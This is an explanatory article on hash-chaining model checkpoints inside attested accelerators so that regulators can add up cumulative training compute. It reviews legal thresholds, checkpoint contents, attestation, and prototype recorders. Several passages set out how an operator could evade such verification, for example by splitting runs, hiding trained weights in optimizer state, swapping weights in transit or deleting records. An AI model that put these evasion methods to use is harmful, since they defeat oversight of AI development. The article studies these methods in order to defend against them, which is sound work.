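# Hash-chaining model checkpoints inside attested AI accelerators

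## Checkpoints, hashes, attestation and the problem of split training runs

Hash-chaining model checkpoints is a proposed way to verify how much computation went into an AI model. Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of accelerators, which are specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The training software periodically saves the job's state as a checkpoint, which a later job can load to continue training. Trusted hardware or firmware would compute a short fingerprint (a hash) of each checkpoint a job loads or saves, and sign a record of the job's fingerprints. A verifier, such as a regulator or treaty body, could then follow the fingerprints from job to job and add up the computation.

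*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes monitoring large training runs through the chips that perform them. It describes the form of cheating that makes hash-chaining checkpoints necessary. A data center operator reports one long training run as many shorter ones, each "initialized" where the last one ended. The operator can report the compute for each job accurately while falsely presenting the jobs as separate models.

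Some numbers make the problem concrete. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a common approximation for large language models of the usual dense design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), P is the number of parameters (mostly weights, the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, the words or word-pieces the model trains on. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the run is split into three jobs of 20 trillion tokens, each takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. On 8,192 NVIDIA H100 chips, each job would last about 24 days at the peak speed and 50% utilization that the Commission assumes in its worked example. A perfect meter on every chip would show three jobs below 10^25 FLOP, so a verifier who judged each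 job separately would pass a run that used 2.5 times the 10^25 threshold.

Shavit's remedy was to require every run to start from random weights generated from a short, checkable seed. But many legitimate jobs start from trained weights, such as resuming after a crash, fine-tuning, or continuing to train a model on new data. For those jobs, a verifier has to know which weights the job started from and how much compute had already gone into training them.

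### Why the legal thresholds need the total

The European Union and California both attach duties to a threshold for total training compute. The AI Act, as consolidated on 27 July 2026 and shown on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The threshold may change. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

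The guidelines settle most of what "cumulative" means. They do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Any further development by the same provider after the start of the large pre-training run, including fine-tuning after release, counts as part of the same model. If a model starts from existing weights, or merges or averages several sets of them, the compute that produced those weights counts too. In the Commission's reading, the three jobs above are therefore one model at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, whatever the operator calls them. The loophole lies in the evidence, because the provider estimates its own compute, to within 30%, and notifies the Commission of the figure and the method. A roughly correct lineage would be precise enough for this estimate, but a missing parent could throw the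 total off by a factor of three.

The count changes when a different company does the later training. Under the Commission's indicative test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unconnected firm adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total, 1.19 × 10^25, is above the 10^25 threshold, but the first firm stopped below it and the second added only 32% of the original compute. The Commission assesses cases individually and counts work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own, so companies can't rely on this as a safe harbor. Even so, a verifier needs to know who ran each job as well as what the job loaded.

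A chain of checkpoints covers the largest part of the EU compute total, but it also misses some other parts. If a provider trains on synthetic data that is not public, the compute used to generate that data counts, including for discarded samples, even though it isn't part of any parent checkpoint's training. The guidelines exclude evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs a second model learns to imitate (distillation).

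California's threshold is ten times higher. Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That figure includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold. The California Department of Technology must review the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. One consideration is whether parties other than the developer can verify that the definition covers a given model, according to the code section reproduced by Counsel Stack.

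At present, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a model presented as new was built on an earlier one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, counts external verifiability among the advantages of compute as a measure, but warns that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified version of an old one. The checks it discusses include comparing two independent estimates of a run's compute, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. Comparing estimates tests the size of a run, and monitoring clusters helps to find undeclared runs. Of the three, only protecting whistleblowers seems likely to reveal that a developer started a supposedly new model from existing weights.

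### What a checkpoint contains

To resume a job exactly, the software needs more than the weights. Most large models train with some version of Adam, an algorithm that keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the latest gradient (the direction and size of the change that would most quickly raise the model's error), then at each step

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

and the weight moves by an amount proportional to −m/√v, leaving aside small corrections. The first moment m smooths the direction of travel. The second moment v tracks how large the gradients have been, so that weights with large or erratic gradients take smaller steps. These averages are the optimizer state, and Shavit notes that a checkpoint should include them when the run uses Adam.

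Precision adds another copy. Accelerators do most of the arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Many individual updates are too small to register at that precision, so the software also holds "master" weights in the 32-bit format FP32 and applies the updates there. For a model with 70 billion weights the sizes come to:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | Size |
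|---|---|---|
| BF16 weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| FP32 master weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam first moment, FP32 | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam second moment, FP32 | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 14 | 980 GB |

The weights that a user would download are thus a seventh of the checkpoint, and the other 840 GB are needed only for training. The checkpoint also includes a few small items, such as the step count, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generators. Even the 140 GB of weights is more than the 80 GB of memory on an H100, so the software splits the model across chips, and each chip or process usually writes its own piece, or shard.

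These figures follow the conventions of common training software, but operators can depart from them. Software can leave out the BF16 copy and regenerate it by rounding the master weights, or store the moments in fewer bits. An operator can also discard all 840 GB and start the next job from the BF16 weights alone, with both moments set to zero. Training recovers quickly, and people routinely start this way when they fine-tune a published model. A record that recognized only complete checkpoints would therefore miss one of the easiest ways to split a run.

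### Hashes, Merkle trees, signatures and chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash. Finding two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash would take on the order of 2^128 attempts by the best known general method, far more than any computer could make. A verifier who holds only the 32-byte hash of a 980 GB checkpoint can therefore recognize the checkpoint later without having seen it before. The verifier cannot work backwards from the hash to the weights, which matters to developers because the weights are so valuable.

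Changing one bit of a file completely changes its hash, so comparing hashes can show that two files are identical but not that they are nearly identical. Rounding a checkpoint to another number format, or just storing its parts in a different order, produces an unrelated hash even though the model is essentially the same.

A Merkle tree extends hashing to data in pieces. Take a checkpoint in four shards, a, b, c and d, and write H for the hash function and | for joining two strings end to end:

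- Hash each shard: H(a), H(b), H(c), H(d).
- Hash the results in pairs: p = H(H(a) | H(b)) and q = H(H(c) | H(d)).
- Hash the pair of pairs: R = H(p | q).

R, the Merkle root, commits to all four shards. Altering a single weight in shard c changes H(c), then q, then R. The tree also makes spot checks quick. To show that c belongs to the checkpoint with root R, the operator provides c, H(d) and p, and the verifier recomputes the path to the root without reading the other three shards. With 1,024 shards, the path would need ten hashes (320 bytes) in addition to the shard.

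A hash alone does not show who produced it. With a digital signature, the holder of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed exactly those bytes. If the private key never leaves a chip, the signature ties the message to that chip.

Suppose the first job saves the checkpoint with root R, and the chip signs an entry E₁ containing R. A second job loads that checkpoint, trains further and saves a new one with root S. Its signed entry E₂ contains R as the parent checkpoint, S as the result, and H(E₁), the hash of the previous entry, which links the two entries in a hash chain. If an operator later changes E₁, for example to lower its compute figure, its hash will no longer match the one in E₂. To repair the chain, the operator would need new signatures from the chip for E₂ and every later entry. The chain makes changes to existing entries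 detectable, but it does not ensure that the chip records every job or that the entries are true.

### What attestation measures

The signature is therefore only as trustworthy as the signer. The standard way to check the signer is attestation, in which a device uses a hardware-protected key to sign a statement identifying itself and the firmware and software it is running. The manufacturer puts a unique private key into the chip and certifies the matching public key. As the machine starts, each layer hashes the next before running it and stores the result, called a measurement, where later software cannot overwrite it. The verifier sends a random number, and the device signs it together with the measurements to show that the response is fresh. The verifier then compares the measurements with published reference values for approved versions.

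A confidential virtual machine builds on this. It is a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host and its administrators. The host's system software can read the memory of an ordinary virtual machine. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Its attestation covers the processor's security software, the initial contents of the virtual machine and the boot software loaded after that. It also shows whether debugging is switched on, which would open the memory to inspection.

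GPUs need their own arrangement because the training happens on them. NVIDIA's recent data-center GPUs have a confidential mode, and Intel (2026) describes how it works with TDX. The GPU and the confidential virtual machine exchange keys and encrypt the data that passes between them. Intel says a GPU alone is not a complete confidential system, because the virtual machine establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data sent to it. Intel therefore recommends a joint attestation in which its service checks the processor's evidence and passes the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. One request covers up to eight GPUs, so the 8,192 chips in the earlier example would take 1,024 requests.

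Intel's sample of the resulting token shows what a verifier gets by default. For each GPU, it lists the hardware model, a device identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on and whether the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values. For the virtual machine, it gives the measurements of the initial image and boot software. The sample also marks the processor platform as "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories. A genuine token can therefore describe a machine with known vulnerabilities, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

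The token has no field for model weights. Suppose two jobs boot the same virtual machine image on the same GPUs with the same driver, but one starts from random numbers and the other reads 980 GB of trained weights from storage. Both produce the same measurements, because the weights are loaded as data after the measurements are taken. Attesting the training script may not distinguish them either, since the script may contain only the name of a folder, and the operator decides what the folder holds. TDX has a spare measurement register that software inside the virtual machine can add to while it runs. A program could put a checkpoint's hash there, though the register is all zeros in Intel's sample.

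Attestation of firmware and software can show that a particular program ran, but not which weights a job loaded. If that program hashes every checkpoint it loads and signs the hashes, the verifier has a reason to believe the record. Most of the disagreement over designs is about where that program should run and whether the operator can bypass it.

### Who might cheat, and with what means

Confidential computing was developed to protect a cloud customer's data from the company that owns the servers. In a training-verification scheme, the owner and the customer may be the same party. This operator keeps the machines in its own building, chooses the software inside the virtual machine, and controls the storage and network around it. Encrypted memory still protects the operator's secrets, but it helps the verifier only if the verifier has approved the software and the hardware resists physical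 tampering by the operator.

Shavit doubts that last condition. According to him, hardware-security specialists generally accept that unlimited physical access to a chip is enough to undermine its attestation and its enforcement of signed firmware. He proposes inspecting a random sample of chips for damage afterwards, since most such attacks leave marks. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also call for strong protection against tampering, potentially by attackers with the resources of a state. Their paper, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, reports on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers.

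Shavit borrows the term "covert adversary" from cryptography for a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A verification scheme therefore has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating, but need not make cheating impossible. An operator's refusal to hand over records would itself raise suspicion. Shavit still allows for an operator willing to use more compute to fake a training history than the real run used. He also allows for several firms pooling their chips under government pressure, each contributing too little to stand out, and for a chipmaker that colludes with the operator to put a back door in the firmware.

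How far to take this depends on who is checking whom. A domestic regulator can fine a company, demand its files and question its staff, and may reasonably assume that the company won't physically open its own processors to forge a log. Under a treaty, the operator may be a government, or a company acting on its orders, with help from an intelligence service. The verifier may be a rival state that trusts neither the chip's designer nor its manufacturer. Confidentiality also limits both kinds of verifier. O'Gara and colleagues want any mechanism to avoid leaking chip owners' intellectual property, and few developers would give a foreign inspector a terabyte of weights just to have a hash checked.

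## How a load-and-save record links jobs and adds up their compute

No single publication appears to set out the whole design of a load-and-save record, so the layout below combines parts that different researchers have published. It relies on one trusted program, the recorder, which hashes whatever state a job loads or saves and signs the result. The basic steps would be the same whether the recorder ran in a confidential virtual machine, in chip firmware or on an added processor.

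*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a way to commit to a training run with hashes. The developer builds a hash tree over the run's checkpoints and training data, including the number of training steps behind each checkpoint. A verifier later recomputes a few stretches of training and checks that the hashes lead to the same root. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests that the chip itself could return a hash of a computation's inputs and outputs, so that the owner can keep both private.

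Two prototypes come closer to a working recorder. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) hashes every input and output of a machine-learning pipeline, signs the hashes with a hardware-protected key, and links each record to the records of its inputs. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 to tie the hashes of a starting model and a resulting model to an attestation of the software and the GPU.

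Both prototypes are meant to show how a model was made, not to add up compute. Methods for adding it up come from work on verifying AI agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chips sign a certificate for each workload and attach the amount of computation to it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) comes closest to a complete design, in which an added processor would send operation counts along with the data.

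### From loading to a signed record

Put together, these parts give seven steps:

1. Load. The operator declares that the job is training and states where in memory the weights will be, as Baker and colleagues suggest. The recorder copies the starting checkpoint from storage into memory that the host cannot alter.
2. Hash the loaded state. This has to happen after the copy, because the operator controls the disk and could otherwise swap the file between the hash and its use. Chantasantitam and colleagues measure inputs only once they are in protected memory for this reason.
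3. Compare. The recorder looks for the hash among the checkpoints that earlier jobs saved, and a match identifies the parent. If there is no match, the job may have started from random weights, from a model trained elsewhere, or from something the operator has not explained.
4. Train. The recorder keeps a count of the operations.
5. Hash the result. The recorder does this before the new checkpoint leaves protected memory.
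6. Sign. Chantasantitam and colleagues put the model hashes into a part of the TDX attestation report that software can fill in. One signature then covers both the program and the models it handled.
7. Append. The record goes into a log that accepts additions but no changes. Atlas uses a Merkle tree for this, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect a later edit to an old record.

The third step can happen when a job loads its input or afterward. In Atlas, a verification service checks each input when the pipeline takes it in and traces its history as far back as the verifier's policy requires. A recorder without a network connection could instead log the hash and leave the matching to the verifier. This is simpler, but it can't stop an unexplained job from running.

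Hashing a large checkpoint takes time. When Chantasantitam and colleagues attested a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a 15 GB model, hashing took about 27 seconds, a rate of roughly 0.55 GB per second. Hashing adds little to a long job. In a fine-tuning run of four and a half hours, it took only 29 seconds in total. But at that rate, a single process would need half an hour to hash the 980 GB checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model, and thousands of chips might have to wait for it to finish.

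To divide the work, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) cuts each large array of numbers into fixed-size chunks, hashes all the chunks in parallel on the accelerators, and then hashes the list of resulting hashes. At the speed above, 1,024 processes each hashing a shard of just under 1 GB would finish in about two seconds.

### What the record contains

| Field | Contents | What the verifier uses it for |
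|---|---|---|
| Parent hashes | Hash of each checkpoint the job loaded, or the seed of a random start | Finding the jobs that came before |
| Output hash | Hash of the checkpoint the job saved | Recognizing the checkpoint when a later job loads it |
| Software measurement | Hash of the recorder and the software around it | Checking that an approved program made the record |
| Device identities and attestation tokens | The chips that took part, with signed evidence about their firmware | Checking the hardware and finding out who ran the job |
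| Compute used | Operations since the job loaded its starting state | Adding up the total |
| Counter | A number that goes up by one with each record | Noticing a missing record |
| Previous record's hash | Hash of the last record from the same recorder | Noticing a changed or deleted record |

The published formats cover different parts of this table. For fine-tuning, Chantasantitam and colleagues include hashes of the starting model, the resulting model and the training configuration, as well as the GPU's token and a challenge that shows the record is fresh. They don't include optimizer state or a compute count. The list of training claims in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) includes the type of accelerator and the start and end times, but not the number of accelerators, so a verifier could not estimate the compute from it.

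Baker and colleagues point out that an operator could mix chips that follow the protocol with chips that do not. If the record includes the device identity of every chip in the cluster, an unauthorized addition becomes visible. Under the European rules it also matters who ran the job, and device identities can show this if somebody keeps a directory of chip owners, as Shavit proposes.

The record's compute field needs an agreed definition of which operations count, as well as a meter. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, which can add about a third to the operations the chips perform. A job of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP would then be recorded as 1.1 × 10^25, above the European threshold of 10^25.

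### Two kinds of link

A record contains two hashes that point backwards. The parent hash shows ancestry by identifying the checkpoint that the job started from, and so the job that saved it. The previous record's hash identifies the last record the same recorder wrote, which makes tampering evident.

These links often point to different jobs. Suppose a cluster runs job A on Monday, an unrelated job Z on Tuesday, and job B, which loads A's checkpoint, on Wednesday. B's parent hash points to A, while its previous-record hash points to Z. If B had run in another data center, its parent hash would still point to A, but its previous-record hash would point to the last job run there.

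A verifier needs both links. If the operator deletes Z's record, the ancestry of B still looks complete, because no job ever loaded Z's output. The verifier can detect the deletion only because B's record contains the hash of the missing record. If the operator deletes the newest record, neither link reveals the deletion, because no other record refers to that record yet. Baker and colleagues therefore want the chip to keep a protected count of its certificates. If the chip reports 212 and the operator hands over 211, the verifier can tell that one is missing.

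Atlas strengthens the ancestry link by putting the hash of each input's record, as well as the hash of the input itself, into the new record, so an operator cannot change a parent's record without breaking its children's records. A verifier should still watch for two records with the same output hash. An operator might disguise a trained checkpoint as data, feed it into a trivial job that writes it out unchanged, and cite that job as the parent in later records. Because the output hashes match, the verifier can tell that both records describe the same model and trace the ancestry of each.

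### Adding up compute over the lineage graph

Following the parent links back from a checkpoint gives its lineage graph. Jobs that run one after another form a chain, and several jobs that start from one checkpoint form a tree. A job that merges models, for example by averaging their weights, has several parents. In-toto and SLSA, the common formats for recording how software was built, assume one parent per step, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), so they would need extending to record merges.

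That work also treats a teacher model as a parent of the model distilled from it, although the Commission does not count the teacher's training. A record should therefore show whether a job loaded a model to continue training it or only to produce outputs for another model to learn from.

For a checkpoint x, let J(x) be the set of jobs that contributed to it: the job that saved x, the jobs that saved its parents, and so on back to the start. If job i used c(i) operations, the cumulative compute is

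C(x) = Σ c(i), summed over every job i in J(x)

A set contains each member only once, which matters as soon as separate branches come back together. Suppose job A trains a model from random weights, jobs B and C each continue from A's checkpoint, and job D merges their results and trains a little further:

| Job | Parents | Own compute | Contributing jobs | Cumulative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
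| A | none | 6 × 10^24 | A | 6 × 10^24 |
| B | A | 5 × 10^24 | A, B | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| C | A | 4 × 10^24 | A, C | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| D | B, C | 1 × 10^24 | A, B, C, D | 1.6 × 10^25 |

No single job reaches 10^25 operations, but D's checkpoint took 1.6 × 10^25 in total. Before the merge, B's checkpoint was over the European threshold and C's was exactly at it.

Adding the cumulative totals of B and C to D's own compute counts A's 6 × 10^24 twice. The result, 2.2 × 10^25, is 37.5% too high, which is outside the 30% margin that the Commission allows for estimates. The error grows with repeated merging. If a developer splits a run into two branches and merges them again ten times in a row, adding the branch totals each time counts the first job 1,024 times.

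Each record therefore has to give the job's own compute, not just a running total, so that the verifier can do the sum. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar sum over signed receipts. Petrie and Aarne keep a separate count for every accelerator to avoid the same double counting.

Long jobs save many checkpoints, and a later job may start from one in the middle. Suppose B saved a checkpoint after 2 × 10^24 operations, and job E started from that one. E inherits 8 × 10^24 operations, and B's later operations don't count toward E's total. The simplest solution is to write a record at every save, covering only the operations since the last save. Each interval then counts as a separate job. The total leaves out work lost in a crash, because no later job loaded it, but the recorder should still log that work so that the verifier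 can account for the chips' time.

### Why the optimizer state needs a hash too

Hashing only the BF16 weights, which are a seventh of the checkpoint, would let an operator pass off a trained model as a new one. The operator could load random BF16 weights, which the recorder hashes, along with the trained model's master weights, which it does not. The first training step would then round the master weights into a new BF16 copy, replacing the random weights with the trained model. That step's gradient would be meaningless, but one such step does little harm to the model, and the record would show a job that started from random weights.

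A training script could also hide trained weights in Adam's two moments, each of which has room for two BF16 copies of the whole model. It could load the weights there and move them into position after the recorder had finished hashing.

Another reason to hash the optimizer state is that checking a stretch of training by repeating it requires the full starting state. Two jobs with the same weights and data but different optimizer moments will produce different results. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for spot-checking training runs in science, includes the weights, the optimizer state and the state of the process that randomly varies the training data in the checkpoint at the start of each segment.

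A single hash over the whole checkpoint has the opposite weakness: it fails to recognize a job that loads only part of it. If a job starts from the BF16 weights alone, the hash of the loaded state will match no earlier checkpoint. A Merkle tree solves this by giving each part its own branch. With w₁₆ and w₃₂ for the hashes of the two copies of the weights, and h_m and h_v for the hashes of the moments, the root is

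R = H( H(w₁₆ | w₃₂) | H(h_m | h_v) )

The recorder compares the branches as well as the root. A job that loads only the BF16 weights matches w₁₆, so it is recorded as a child of the job that saved them. It inherits the parent's full cumulative compute because nearly everything the model has learned is in the weights. With β₂ at 0.95, a common setting for large language models, the optimizer's second moment mostly reflects the last few dozen steps, so resetting it loses very little from a run that lasted weeks.

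As an exception to this rule, the recorder should ignore matching hashes of all-zero data. Adam's moments start at zero in every new run, so unrelated jobs training models of the same size and layout will begin with identical moment hashes.

### What a valid chain proves

Suppose a verifier checks every signature, confirms that every measurement shows approved software, and follows the parent links from a finished model back to random weights. If the hardware and software worked correctly, the verifier knows exactly which states the jobs loaded and saved, which devices they ran on, and how much compute each job used. The total recorded compute is close to a minimum for the amount used to train the model.

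A developer that wants to show it stayed below a threshold has to establish a maximum, which is harder. The total is a maximum only if all of the following are true:

- The recorder is genuine. The hardware has kept its signing key secret, and the operator could not alter the recorder or train without it.
- The recorder hashed the state that the job really trained. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could encode weights in harmless-looking inputs or outputs. Timing is a risk too. Shavit wanted firmware to take its snapshots at random moments, because an operator who knows when the next one is due can swap in false weights. Loads and saves happen at known moments, so the recorder has to prevent such a swap in some other way.
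- The same checkpoint gives the same hash however many chips it is spread across. Otherwise an honest job that resumes on a different number of chips will seem to have loaded an unknown model.
- Nobody changes the weights between one job's save and the next job's load, or a record covers the change. Even a harmless conversion to another number format breaks the match. If unexplained loads become routine, a dishonest one will be hard to pick out.
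- Every line of ancestry begins with random weights, or with an outside model whose training compute the verifier knows.
- The operation counts are accurate.
- The records are complete. They cover every relevant job on every chip the operator has, including chips the operator has not declared.

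## The case for recording inside confidential virtual machines

The quickest way to deploy a recorder is as software on machines that operators already own. A confidential virtual machine on the host would load each checkpoint, hash it, send it to the GPUs and sign a record when the job ends. This software could work with NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and with newer ones. Building security hardware into accelerators would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with such hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier training, counting from when the chipmaker starts work. Changing the chip designs would take one to four of those years, and the rest would be spent waiting for the previous generation to become obsolete.

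This approach also keeps the weights private, because the recorder handles the whole checkpoint but the verifier receives only hashes, compute counts and signatures. If the rules change, for instance on which operations count, the verifier can approve a new version of the recorder without any change to the chips. Operators also have their own reason to use confidential virtual machines, because they help protect valuable weights from theft. According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, AI companies are already exploring them, and the large cloud providers offer GPUs that support them.

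### Early systems and what they sign

*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind that runs entirely on a processor. The system trains a model inside an enclave, a region of memory that Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolate from the rest of the machine. The enclave reads a dataset, a description of the model's architecture and a file of training settings, hashing files as it reads them. When training ends, the enclave signs hashes of the finished model, the architecture and the dataset. The enclave's measurement covers the Python code and libraries used for training.

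In Laminator, recording added at most 0.32% to the training time. Training was very slow because it ran without a GPU. A text classifier with two million parameters took 59 hours. Laminator's training record has no field for starting weights, since the enclave builds each model from its architecture file.

AICert, a tool from the company Mithril Security, records what a job started from. It relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software can add hashes to but can't overwrite until the machine restarts. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* explains that AICert puts the hashes of the base model and other inputs in one register and the hashes of the outputs in another. The TPM signs both registers along with its measurements of the software. AICert's report also gives the amount of compute, as counted by the training library.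 AICert therefore records the parent, result and compute, which are the three central fields of a lineage record.

Its protection is weaker than an enclave's, though. A TPM doesn't encrypt memory, so someone who controls the host could alter the training program after the TPM has measured it. Users also check some input files against SHA-1 hashes, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A lineage record would need a stronger hash function, such as SHA-256.

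EQTY Lab's product, Verifiable Compute, uses keys held in both the processor and the GPU. According to Petrie and Aarne, these keys sign a record of the software loaded at the start, along with a temporary session key. The session key then signs any code or data the job loads later, which would include a checkpoint. An auditor needs detailed logs containing all the software and data to check the result, and few developers would hand those over. Petrie and Aarne suggest automating the check, so that the session key signs a certificate showing only that the job passed. Automation should be easier for claims about compute than for most others, because the verifier mainly has to match hashes and add up numbers.

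Atlas covers more of the pipeline, signing hashes at every stage from data preparation to deployment. Its records use a format that news organizations and software companies developed for tracing edited photographs. Atlas added less than 8% overhead when Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning the small language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. But it did not attest GPUs, and its designers left training across several machines to future work.

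### How PAL\*M covers the GPU

PAL\*M, which shares three authors with Laminator, brings the GPU inside the trusted boundary. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested it on a machine with an Intel Xeon processor, 512 GB of main memory and one H100 GPU with 94 GB of its own memory. They gave a TDX virtual machine 128 GB of the main memory and exclusive use of the GPU.

The key exchange between the GPU and the virtual machine follows an industry protocol called SPDM and ties all later traffic to that GPU. The record also includes the GPU's attestation token. If the operator attaches a GPU that has no confidential mode, the token will be missing and the verifier can reject the record.

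When the job finishes, the program in the virtual machine assembles the name of the operation, a challenge, and the hashes of the inputs and outputs. For a long training job, the challenge would come from a timestamp, because the verifier need not be online. The processor combines these items with its measurement of the virtual machine and adds an authentication code, using a key that no software can read. The host then carries this report to a separate Intel enclave, which checks the code and signs the final statement, called a quote. Any change the host made to the report on the way would invalidate the code.

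The researchers modeled this exchange in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, and confirmed that the protocol met their security goals. Their model treats the virtual machine and the GPU as a single trusted unit, so it doesn't test the link between the two. They also exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

A verifier can chain the quotes by matching hashes, from one training job to the next or from a fine-tuning job to an answer from the resulting model. Unlike Atlas, PAL\*M does not put the hash of an earlier record into a later one, so a verifier could not detect from the chain that a record had been deleted.

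### What the recording costs

The overhead depends mostly on where the training data is. If the dataset fits in protected memory, the program hashes it once. Larger datasets stay on disk, and the program reads records from them in random order as needed (memory mapping). Because the disk is outside the trusted boundary, PAL\*M has to hash each record as it arrives.

An ordinary hash chain would give a different result for every reading order. PAL\*M instead multiplies the records' hashes together:

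M = h(d₁ | 1) × h(d₂ | 2) × … × h(dₙ | n) mod q

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, h is a function that turns its input into a number, and q is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so random sampling doesn't change the result. Including the position exposes an operator who returns a different record from the one the program requested. The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once.

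| Job | Time without recording | Time with recording | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data in memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.01% |
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data in memory | 268.30 min | 268.81 min | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.4% |
| Storing Llama-3.1-8B's weights in fewer bits | 12.9 min | 13.5 min | 5.1% |
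| Computing dataset statistics, data on disk | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 74% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues express overhead as a share of the total time, so they give 42.5% for the last row. By the same measure, they put common operations below 11%, although two of their results are slightly higher, at 11.2% for a test of Llama's general knowledge and 11.4% for a chat session. Hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds regardless of the job, which is little compared with the 43 milliseconds it takes to train GPT-2 on a record, but a lot compared with the 4 milliseconds it takes to compute statistics on one.

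A record meant only for adding up compute could leave out the training data, and with it the most expensive hashing.

These comparisons leave out the overhead of confidential computing, because the runs without recording also took place in a TDX virtual machine. Spoczynski and colleagues cite earlier work that put this overhead below 10% for models such as Llama 2 running on processors. The experiments were also small. GPT-2, the only model that PAL\*M trained from scratch, has 124 million parameters, and the fine-tuning runs updated only a small set of added weights.

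### Which records would let a verifier follow a resumed job

Some of these systems record the starting weights, but none of their published definitions names the optimizer state.

| System | Starting weights | Optimizer state | Compute used | GPU attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | No | No | No | No |
| AICert | Yes | If listed as an input | Yes | Not described |
| Verifiable Compute | As loaded data | As loaded data | Not described | Yes |
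| Atlas | Yes | If part of an input file | No | No |
| PAL\*M, training | No | No | No | Yes |
| PAL\*M, weight optimization | Yes | No | No | Yes |

PAL\*M defines one record for training a model and another for changing an existing one. The training record contains hashes of the architecture, dataset, settings, tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and finished model. The weight-optimization record is for fine-tuning, compressing or pruning a model. It has the starting model in place of the architecture and also covers the type of change and any added weights.

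Resuming a pre-training run fits neither definition well. If an operator labeled the resumed job as training, the record would show no parent, and the verifier would have to inspect the approved program to confirm that it could start only from random weights. A weight-optimization record would show the parent's weights but not Adam's two moments, so an operator could still use the trick described earlier and hide trained weights by loading them as optimizer state.

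The fix is simple in principle. Any job that can load weights should use a record with a parent field, and "model" should mean the whole checkpoint. PAL\*M says that a new kind of record needs only another measuring script, and AICert shows that a compute count can be recorded alongside the hashes. All of this is software, so a verifier could require it without waiting for new hardware.

### From one GPU to a rack

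Large models present a harder problem. PAL\*M assumes that the model fits in one GPU's memory and, like Atlas, leaves distributed training for future work. Unprotected links between GPUs threaten integrity as well as secrecy. At the start of a job, training software may have one process load the weights and send them to the others. An operator who controlled an unprotected network could replace the weights in transit, after the recorder had hashed the real ones.

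Confidential computing has spread quickly beyond single machines. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that NVIDIA's version worked on one server with Intel or AMD processors, but not across servers or with NVIDIA's Grace processors. By June 2026, Intel offered joint attestation of its virtual machines with NVIDIA's H100s and with B200s, from the later Blackwell generation. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* adds Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

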